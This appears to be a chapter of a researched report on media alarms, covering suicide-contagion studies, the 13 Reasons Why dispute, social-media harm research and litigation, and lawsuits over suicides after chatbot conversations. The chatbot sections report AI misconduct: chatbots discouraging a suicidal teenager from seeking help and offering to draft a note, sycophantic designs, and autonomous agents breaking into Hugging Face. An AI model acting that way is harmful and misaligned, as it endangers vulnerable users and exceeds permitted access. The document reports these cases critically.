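By 2019 researchers had published more than 150 studies of media reports and suicide, many of them poor. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a meta-analysis in the medical journal BMJ, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) based their main estimates on the 20 studies they considered most reliable.

| What the media reported | Studies | Change in suicides | Plausible range (95% interval) |
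|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 14 | 13% more | 8% to 18% more |
| The method a celebrity used | 11 | 30% more by that method | 18% to 44% more |
| One extra article about suicide of any kind | 5 | 0.2% more | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more |

The celebrity studies typically covered the four weeks after a death. Suicides rose by about 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of politicians and other public figures. The British charity Samaritans, in its *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), reports 1,841 additional American deaths in the five months after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014.

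The 13% may be somewhat too high. Studies that found little effect seem to be missing from the published literature, as in research on video games. Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about Williams, and the estimate drops to 10% if only the best of those three is counted. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say that before-and-after comparisons cannot prove causation.

The result for ordinary reports is harder to interpret. Most of those studies covered only the day or so after a report, and they counted every article that mentioned suicide, including stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis. Such stories appear to protect readers, which researchers call the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of killing himself. Helpful and harmful articles could therefore cancel each other out in the total. Still, the evidence supports alarm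 about prominent coverage of famous people's suicides much better than alarm about every article that mentions suicide.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

The evidence on fiction is still weaker, as the dispute over Netflix's *13 Reasons Why* showed. The series, released on March 31, 2017, is about a high school girl who dies by suicide and leaves recordings for the classmates she blames. In 2019 a team led by Jeffrey Bridge of Nationwide Children's Hospital reported that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 had exceeded the forecast for the rest of 2017, but the increase was only among boys.

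In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) found this odd because people usually imitate someone like themselves. He also noticed that the forecast was nearly flat, although youth suicide had been climbing since 2008 and had risen by 20% among males aged 15 to 19 between 2016 and 2017. When he removed the long-term trend from the same data, boys' suicides were high in April but had been just as high in March, before the release. Girls' suicides rose a little in April, but chance could explain the increase.

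Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that boys could also identify with the heroine's distress, and that boys account for most suicides at that age. They suggested that advance promotion of the series might explain the rise in March. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that nobody who studied imitation would expect a trailer to have as much effect as the show.

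Other studies have not settled the matter. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of research on the series, describes a Canadian study that counted 40 more deaths than expected among Ontarians under 30, in both sexes. It also describes a later analysis by Romer that extended the American data to 2018 and again found no effect. Romer is probably right that the American figures do not show a rise caused by the series, but monthly totals are too crude to rule out a small one. In July 2019, with the question still open, Netflix cut the scene that showed the death.

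### Why this evidence was stronger

Phillips had an advantage over the critics of comics and games because a front-page story appears on a known date. Most American children read comics year after year, so there was no earlier period without comics to use for comparison. He could also use death records for the whole country instead of a psychiatrist's selected patients or the list of clippings that campaigners against Dungeons and Dragons relied on. But national totals cannot show whether the people who died had seen the story.

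Researchers also proposed an explanation that could be tested. They suggested that a vulnerable person may identify with someone who has died, come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble, or learn of a method. Well-known entertainers seem to have the largest effect, as we would expect if identification matters. Suicides by the reported method also rise more than suicides in general, which fits with people learning of a method from the reports. A general increase in unhappiness would not explain that difference.

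Video game researchers also had a theory and laboratory experiments, but they mostly measured blasts of noise and answers to questionnaires, whereas the suicide studies counted deaths. The effects of reducing exposure also differed between comics and suicide reporting. Juvenile court cases kept rising after crime and horror comics had largely disappeared, while deaths on the Vienna underground fell after the newspapers changed their coverage and did not climb back.

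### Voluntary guidelines

The World Health Organization followed with advice to journalists in 2000. The 2023 edition, written with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, has 14 recommendations. It advises reporters to leave out the method, the location and the contents of any note, and not to give a single cause or put the story at the top of the news. It also advises them to tell readers where to find help. In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988 at any hour, and people in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans free on 116 123.

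Some countries' press codes include such rules, but in most places they are not binding. HoldtheFrontPage's *'Don't splash on suicides', mental health charity urges editors* reports that the Independent Press Standards Organisation, a British press regulator, circulated one version of the Samaritans guidelines but left it to editors to decide how prominently to run a story. In the United States, a law against describing a suicide in the news would be a content rule and would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. Reporting guidelines also lack an enforcer like the wholesalers who refused comics without a seal.

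Guidelines have improved reporting somewhat. Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, articles were about a third more likely to omit the method, 16% more likely to avoid giving a single cause, and 56% more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention. The researchers found no clear improvement on the other ten recommendations they could assess.

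Only three studies measured deaths. Together they suggest a 3% fall, but the plausible range is 16% fewer deaths to 11% more. Austria had the largest fall. Results in Canada were weaker, and some journalists there had opposed the guidelines. Several members of the review team had worked on the studies they reviewed, and they credit the better results to involving journalists from the start.

Many reporters know the advice but do not follow all of it. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Safe reporting saves lives* describes a University of Washington study of 50 journalists. Thirty-five knew that coverage could lead to further suicides and said their newsrooms tried to prevent this, but some still used standard reporting practices that conflict with the guidelines. This is partly because reporters are trained to find out exactly what happened and why, while following the guidelines means holding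 some of that back.

### How reporters cover chatbot deaths

Stories about suicides after long conversations with chatbots present the same conflict. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about 36 cases. Most of the cases were suicides, and some were psychiatric hospitalizations. Several things the researchers recorded overlap with the guidelines' recommendations, though they did not score the articles against the guidelines.

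Only 18 of the 71 articles (25%) told readers where to get help. The researchers classed 29 of the headlines as alarmist. Just four articles mentioned any other explanation for what had happened, although most people who die by suicide have several serious troubles at once. When the researchers could identify the main cause an article gave, it was the chatbot's behavior about three quarters of the time. Calls for regulation appeared in 85% of the articles that the researchers could classify on this point.

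The sample came from the top results of Google News searches for phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide", so it probably overrepresents dramatic stories. It also cannot show whether any of the coverage led to further deaths. Most of the people in these stories were unknown to the public, so the BMJ figures suggest a smaller risk than after a celebrity's death. But some of the stories were very prominent, and many were about teenagers, whom Samaritans considers especially susceptible.

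Lawsuits make the guidelines harder to follow. A family suing a chatbot company has to argue that the product caused the death, and the main evidence is often the conversation. Chat logs or screenshots were the most common evidence in the articles, and police or medical records appeared in only one. Samaritans advises against publishing notes "or similar messages" left by someone who has died, but a reporter who leaves out the whole conversation cannot show what the chatbot did. Reporters can quote the chatbot's replies sparingly, omit any mention of method, and describe the person's other difficulties. So far they have taken more care over legal risk. The articles usually described the link between chatbot and harm as "alleged", which protects a newspaper from a libel suit but doesn't inform readers about the person's other difficulties.

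## Social media: an alarm still disputed while the rules arrive

Researchers could measure the effect of suicide reports because each story appeared on a known date. But most teenagers took up smartphones and social media within the same few years, so there are few non-users to compare them with. Their mental health got worse over that period. In a US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 with symptoms of a major depressive episode rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 29% in 2021. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline in mental health was caused by social media.

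### Haidt and the critics

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between 2010 and 2015 phones took up much of the time children had spent playing and seeing friends. He says phones also made them sleep less, fragmented their attention and made some of them addicted, and that social media harmed girls most. He points to similar rises in distress in several English-speaking countries and wants to keep children off social media until they are 16.

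The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed the book in *Nature* and objected that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects this large and mostly found either none or small, mixed ones. She argued that being troubled may lead teenagers to use social media more, or differently. She also worried that the alarm would distract people from causes such as poverty and violence. Other researchers attribute part of the rise to changes in how American doctors screen for depression and record self-harm.

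Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in thousands of defensible ways, to avoid picking a method for its result. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. This is the figure critics quote most. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied that this average combined boys with girls and social media with television. Looking only at girls and social media, they found a correlation of about 0.20.

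If well-being were scored like IQ, a teenager who used the technology more than about five in six other teenagers did would score one point below average by the first estimate and three points below by the second. Neither estimate shows whether the heavy use or the unhappiness came first.

Two recent studies that followed children over time had conflicting results. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, with a standardized effect of 0.07 to 0.09. Rising symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against Odgers's explanation. But Cheng and colleagues, who followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester for three school years, found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression.

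Experiments are better at establishing cause and effect, but most of them involve adults. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Compared with people who left for only one week, emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the dates when Facebook reached different American colleges to estimate that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

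Haidt's side has a good answer to these small numbers, which is that experiments on individuals cannot measure what a whole school would gain from leaving together. A student who quits alone still lives among people who are all on the app, and may just miss out. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that college students would need to be paid about $59 to leave TikTok for a month on their own, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave.

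In a chapter for the *World Happiness Report 2026*, Haidt and Zach Rausch ask separately whether social media is safe for children and whether it caused the rise in depression. The evidence on safety is stronger. Social media probably does a little harm on average and more to some children, and Orben herself has found that girls of 11 to 13 may be especially sensitive to it. It is much less clear that social media caused most of the rise in depression. The share of American teenagers with a depressive episode fell from about 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, even though teenagers kept using their phones.

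Orben is now helping to run a trial in Bradford, England, that limits social media for whole year groups of pupils, which should capture some of the group effect. She and her colleagues do not expect results before 2027.

### What the company files added

Outside researchers usually have to ask teenagers how long they spend online. Social media companies have exact records, and can change a feature for some users and compare them with the rest.

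Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked much of the company's research in 2021. In one study of Instagram, which Meta owns, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said the app made them feel worse. Newspapers often reported this as a third of all teenage girls. Meta objected that the question went only to girls who already felt bad, and that on most other problems more of them said Instagram helped than hurt.

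Lawsuits produced much more, because each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. According to a court filing unsealed in November 2025, Meta ran a study called Project Mercury in which people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The company dropped the project and did not publish the result. Some staff thought bad press about Facebook had influenced the participants. This is possible, since people who have read criticism of an app may expect to feel better after quitting it.

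Like published research, the files rely heavily on what users say about themselves, so they are not much better evidence of how large the harm is, but they are far better evidence of what executives knew and what they told parents. Whether or not social media causes depression, parents would want to know that in another internal survey, about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week.

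Juries saw Meta's internal documents within a few years, whereas Fredric Wertham's case files on comics stayed closed for decades. Hall reported in *Internal Meta documents were at the center* (2026) that internal documents were also central to Tennessee's separate lawsuit against the company.

### Two verdicts in 2026

In March a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman known as Kaley after finding that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their apps and had failed to warn of the dangers, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. The jury ruled on one person's case and did not have to decide how many other teenagers the apps had harmed.

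In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each violation. After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community as a whole. He found that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had contributed to depression, eating disorders and suicide risk among the state's young people, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment.

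This is the closest any of these cases has come to a ruling on the question that divides Haidt and Odgers. But "contributed to" is a modest standard, because a judge can find that a product was one of several causes without estimating how many cases of depression it added.

Biedscheid also ordered a cap of 90 hours a month for minors, warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he did not order Meta to change its algorithms, partly because of the First Amendment. Meta has said it will appeal.

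Most other cases ended before a verdict. A Kentucky school district settled with four companies in May, shortly before trial. Meta settled during jury selection in the second Los Angeles trial. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday.

### The $18 billion settlement

The largest case began in 2023, when 29 states sued Meta in federal court. They alleged that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that enough facts were in dispute to require a trial. The trial opened in Oakland on August 18 with four of the states, and jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Meta settled eight days later, before its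 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify.

The deal covers 48 states, including many that had not joined the original suit. Meta must pay about $12–13 billion over 10 years. The total rises to about $18 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Even $18 billion is only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts", as Ortutay, Chan and Huamani reported in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026).

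Meta (2026) lists what will change for users under 18:

- The apps will stop after two hours a day in total, and between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limit.
- Meta will mute most notifications during school hours and interrupt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
- Teenagers will not see how many likes a post has, and can choose a feed that is not personalized.
- Meta will block extreme makeup filters, as it already does cosmetic surgery filters.
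- It will do more to detect users who lie about their age.

An independent auditor will check compliance. Most of the terms last 10 years, but the daily limit and the night block last only five unless YouTube and TikTok sign up.

The time limits do not apply to private messages, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. That exemption is sensible for Instagram, but people use AI companions almost entirely through private messages. Experts quoted in ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026) also doubted that the settlement's protections could easily carry over to AI.

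### Which rules the courts allow

While the lawsuits went on, states also passed laws, many of which the industry group NetChoice challenged. The Supreme Court improved the states' chances in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. He reasoned that the state may require proof of age because minors have no right to see such material, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see it.

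*Paxton* did not overturn *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the video game case. Minors have a right to most of what they see on Instagram, as they do to violent games, so *Paxton* does not settle how courts should treat social media. Courts have since reached different conclusions.

| Rule | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California: no personalized feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | Mostly allowed |
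| California: like counts hidden from minors by default | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | Blocked |
| Colorado: on-screen warnings to minors about health effects | Federal trial judge, November 2025 | Blocked |
| Florida: no accounts under 14, parental consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit, November 2025 | Allowed while the case continues |
| Virginia: one hour a day per app for under-16s unless a parent changes it | Federal trial judge, early 2026 | Blocked |
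| Ohio: no accounts for under-16s without a parent's consent | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Allowed |

The Ohio panel was divided, and its majority called the law a "marginal burden" on speech, according to Reason's *6th Circuit backs ban on Ohio minors using social media* (2026), which notes that adults would also have to prove their age. Techdirt's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* (2026) accuses the judges of relying on quotations taken out of context and falling for a moral panic.

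The scientific dispute directly affected a judge's ruling on Colorado's required warnings about social media and the developing brain. A state can usually make a company print a plain fact, such as a list of ingredients, but it has much less power to make a company repeat a disputed claim. The judge treated Colorado's warnings as disputed claims. Such a law would have a better chance if researchers agreed about the harm.

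Appeals courts have become more willing to let states decide who may open an account, while judges have mostly blocked rules about what platforms must show or hide. Virginia's time limit fits this pattern less well. It looks like a design rule because it restricts time rather than any message, but the judge saw it as rationing speech that minors have a right to. The judge noted that a teenager could watch a long religious service on a streaming service but not on YouTube.

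Oddly, Ohio can bar a 15-year-old from Instagram unless a parent consents, while Virginia cannot set a one-hour default limit that a parent may lift. This is partly because different courts heard the cases. Trial judges have blocked parental consent laws in other states, including Arkansas and Georgia, and higher courts may yet reverse some of the decisions in the table.

Meta's settlement sets a daily limit much like Virginia's and requires the company to hide like counts, as California tried to do by law. Because Meta agreed to these terms, no judge had to decide whether a legislature could impose them. The Comics Code also avoided court review because publishers agreed to it, but the states can take Meta to court if it breaks the settlement.

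### Australia's ban

Australia went further than any American state. Since December 10, 2025, the largest platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from holding an account, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The wife of South Australia's premier read Haidt's book and urged him to act, and his state's proposal helped start the national law.

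By mid-January 2026 the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This total doesn't show how many children lost access. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, but many had several accounts, and some of the accounts were probably inactive. The regulator later found that many under-16s were still on the platforms and began investigating several of the biggest companies. Children can also watch YouTube without logging in.

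These figures measure only how well companies are enforcing the ban, and nobody yet knows whether it has improved anyone's mental health. The regulator has commissioned a study that will follow more than 4,000 children and their families for at least two years. South Korea's night-time gaming ban is a reason for caution, since it added only about a minute and a half to teenagers' sleep.

### What a settlement proves about harm

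Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no legal standard of care outside the states that signed it. Individuals and school districts can still sue. The Oakland jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone or whether its design had harmed children. Even a verdict for the states might not have fully settled the question of harm, because several of their claims were about false statements and children's data.

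The size of the payment is a poor guide to the size of the harm. A company that saw a one in ten chance of losing $200 billion could reasonably pay $20 billion to avoid the risk, even if it was sure its product was safe. The sums at stake were that large. Bloomberg Intelligence put the industry's theoretical liability to school districts alone at almost $400 billion, according to Claims Journal (2026).

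Decades before American tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay the states more than $200 billion, researchers had shown that smokers were many times more likely to get lung cancer. People believe that smoking causes cancer because of that research, not because of the settlement. Nobody has found an effect of social media on depression anywhere near as large as the effect of smoking on lung cancer.

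The settlement does show that Meta can run Instagram with a daily limit and a night-time block, which makes it harder for a competitor to argue that such limits are impossible. Researchers should also be able to compare teenagers on either side of Florida's state line, because the new limits will start on a known date in 48 states but not in Florida. The comparison will be imperfect, because Florida has its own law on accounts and teenagers who reach Meta's limit can move to TikTok.

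## Deaths linked to chatbots: the lawsuits and how the press told them

The families suing chatbot companies have saved conversations, some thousands of messages long, in which a young person described suicidal thoughts and the software replied. (Readers in the United States who are struggling can call or text 988.) Researchers who study social media, by contrast, mostly have averages to argue about. Two of the lawsuits have shaped much of the coverage.

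### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His favorite played a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the product. Futurism reports that she alleged the chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused him and that his obsessive use of the app led to his death.

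Garcia relied heavily on the chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) mentions her allegation that a chatbot asked Setzer whether "he had a plan" for suicide. In the last exchange, which her lawyers reproduced in screenshots, the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to "come home". Garcia took this as encouragement to die. The line is ambiguous on its own, because a program playing a romantic character might produce it for any user. But Setzer had already told the same chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and the company had built nothing to alert a parent.

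In court, Character.AI argued mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, including "speech allegedly resulting in suicide". In public, the company said it cared deeply about its users' safety and that Setzer had rewritten some of the chatbot's most explicit replies himself. The app let users edit replies, so a screenshot did not always show what the software had written. The company's records could have shown which replies Setzer had edited, but the case ended before a jury saw them.

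Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, had died three months before Setzer, after confiding in another Character.AI chatbot. Her parents did not sue until September 2025, and her case drew much less attention than his.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents spent 10 days reading the messages he had left, according to The Independent, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His father said, "He would be here but for ChatGPT."

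*First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine) objects both to what ChatGPT wrote and to decisions that OpenAI made. In the logs it quotes, ChatGPT answered Adam's questions about methods, offered to help him write a note and advised him not to confide in his mother for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This is probably the most damaging exchange in the case, because Adam had described a way of getting help and ChatGPT steered him away from it.

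The Raines trace how OpenAI changed its instructions to ChatGPT. Until May 2024, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm. Days before releasing its new model GPT-4o, the company told ChatGPT to give users who raised the subject a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of forbidden content and asked for "extra care" instead. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The Raines blame the February change, but he was also becoming more unwell in those months, so the timing doesn't prove that the new instructions were responsible.

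Their evidence about long conversations is stronger. They cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways. Still, on the day the family sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", which would apply to any user who talked to ChatGPT for hours.

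OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It wrote that a full reading of the chats showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also wrote that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it that people ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of finding fault with everyone but itself.

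The two sides disagree less about the chat record than about whether the harmful replies made a difference. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the Raines quoted "selective portions" of the chats, but does not call the quotations false. The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT often suggested getting help, and even quote a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

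### What the logs can and cannot prove

Chat logs are a kind of evidence that nobody had in the earlier alarms. A log contains the product's exact words to one person, with the time of each message. Fredric Wertham had to infer what a comic had done to a child, and critics of Dungeons and Dragons often knew only that a dead teenager had owned the books. A log is also much harder to falsify than Wertham's case notes, because the company has its own copy and every reason to check.

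Logs may also help families show that a company could have foreseen a death, which Sheila Watters failed to do in her suit over Dungeons and Dragons. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, OpenAI had far more warning than any game publisher. However, a flag does not mean that a person read the message, and the same software rated the last photograph Adam sent as showing no risk of self-harm. The Raines treat that score as a failure of the product, while OpenAI could cite it to argue that its systems had not recognized the emergency.

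Word counts from the chat logs are of limited use. The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *A teenager started by asking AI for help with his homework* (2025) repeats the second figure and notes that it is six times the first. But ChatGPT usually writes longer messages than its users do, and a reply that gives a suicide helpline number also counts as a mention. The count of referrals to help is no more reliable. OpenAI says there were more than 100, while the Washington Post counted 74 warnings, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. Neither figure shows what ChatGPT did afterward. In several of the exchanges the Raines quote, it recommended help and then continued the conversation that had prompted the warning.

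Outsiders have mostly seen excerpts of the conversations in these cases. The full conversations were still not public in December 2025, according to a Washington Post article quoted by Currier. The Raines' lawyers gave the newspaper their analysis of Adam's account, so even that more careful coverage relied on one side's material. OpenAI had submitted the transcripts under seal, and wrote that month that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

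Even a complete log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Adam might have told his mother, or he might have told nobody and died sooner. The writer Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie confided in ChatGPT before her death, told WKBW that "we won't and can't know" whether Sophie would otherwise have been more willing to confide in a person.

The cases that reach court are also a selected group, like the deaths listed by campaigners against Dungeons and Dragons. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. Chat logs can therefore show that a product behaved dangerously in a particular conversation, but researchers need to study whole populations of users to estimate whether chatbots raise or lower the number of deaths.

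### The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first important ruling came on May 21, 2025, when Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's lawsuit. At this stage a judge assumes, without deciding, that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had protected books, films and video games. Conway replied that the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a language model are speech. Legal Newsline quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", and FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* reports that she added "at this stage".

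She also ruled that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". This is hard to reconcile with her first finding, because if the output is not speech, it is unclear what users have a right to receive. The ruling gives other companies an argument to develop. Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and let the claims over defective design, negligence and Google's role go forward.

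Some reports claimed more than the judge had ruled, including one headlined *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, such as weak age checks, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This is close to the distinction between design rules and content rules. A family has an easier case if it sues over missing age checks than over something the chatbot said, although the chatbot's words are usually the most powerful evidence in these cases.

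Free speech groups disliked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong to leave that question open. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Law that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could dictate what chatbots tell people about gender or marriage. She compared chatbots to the video games the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for Garcia, answered that a chatbot's output does not communicate anyone's thoughts, because the software is "on its own" once its designers set rough limits.

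The law professor Eugene Volokh raised a different objection, that *Romeo and Juliet* also romanticizes teenage suicide and that no jury should decide whether Shakespeare was unreasonable. One weakness of the comparison is that a chatbot, unlike a play, produces its reply for one person, who may have just described wanting to die. Justice Alito had a similar worry about interactive games in *Brown*. Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, gives what may be the most practical answer, that some speech is unprotected and some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. A court could therefore accept that chatbot output is speech and still let a family sue over it.

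No higher court ruled on the matter in Garcia's case. On January 7, 2026, Character.AI and Google disclosed that they had agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, but they did not publish the terms. Conway's order remains one trial judge's preliminary opinion, which other judges may follow or ignore.

### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI has not settled with the Raines. California's courts have combined their suit with others over ChatGPT in a single San Francisco proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion covering eight of these suits, five of which involve the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Although coverage has focused on teenagers, three of the five were adults, and a law that protected only minors would not have applied to them.

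By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, filed one of the newer ones. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families as still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

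OpenAI's defense relies partly on Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The law is an awkward fit because ChatGPT composed the replies itself. But if a court accepted the argument, many of these cases could end without a decision on whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

### The states sue

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, the day after the settlements became public. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by lawyers who advise companies, calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state's outside law firm had also helped lead the lawsuits over opioids and social media.

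Kentucky alleges that Character.AI marketed its app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that some chatbots imitated characters from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and others called themselves psychologists or doctors. The state cites the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old, and describes a girl who mentioned suicide about 50 times without the company alerting her parents. It wants $2,000 for each willful violation. Pennsylvania also sued Character.AI in 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed medical professionals.

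In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive business practices. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The eight states filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) shows that long passages of their complaints are identical.

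The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety it did not deliver. They point to dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and suicide, the collection of children's data, and a design that flatters users to keep them talking. They also cite OpenAI's autonomous agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*. The states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT and limits on building AI that can improve itself. An alarm about children has started to include other fears about the same company, much as the campaign against Dungeons and Dragons moved from suicide to Satanism, although in this case the break-in really happened.

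OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers and that rules should cover the whole industry. It told the Associated Press that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures help show how typical the lawsuits are, but an average gives little information about the heaviest users. By his parents' count, Adam Raine spent 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March 2025, about 15 times as long.

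A state suing over deceptive marketing has an advantage over a bereaved family because the state mainly has to show that the company misled customers about safety, and may not need to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death. The Federal Trade Commission's case against the maker of Fortnite was easier to prove for a similar reason.

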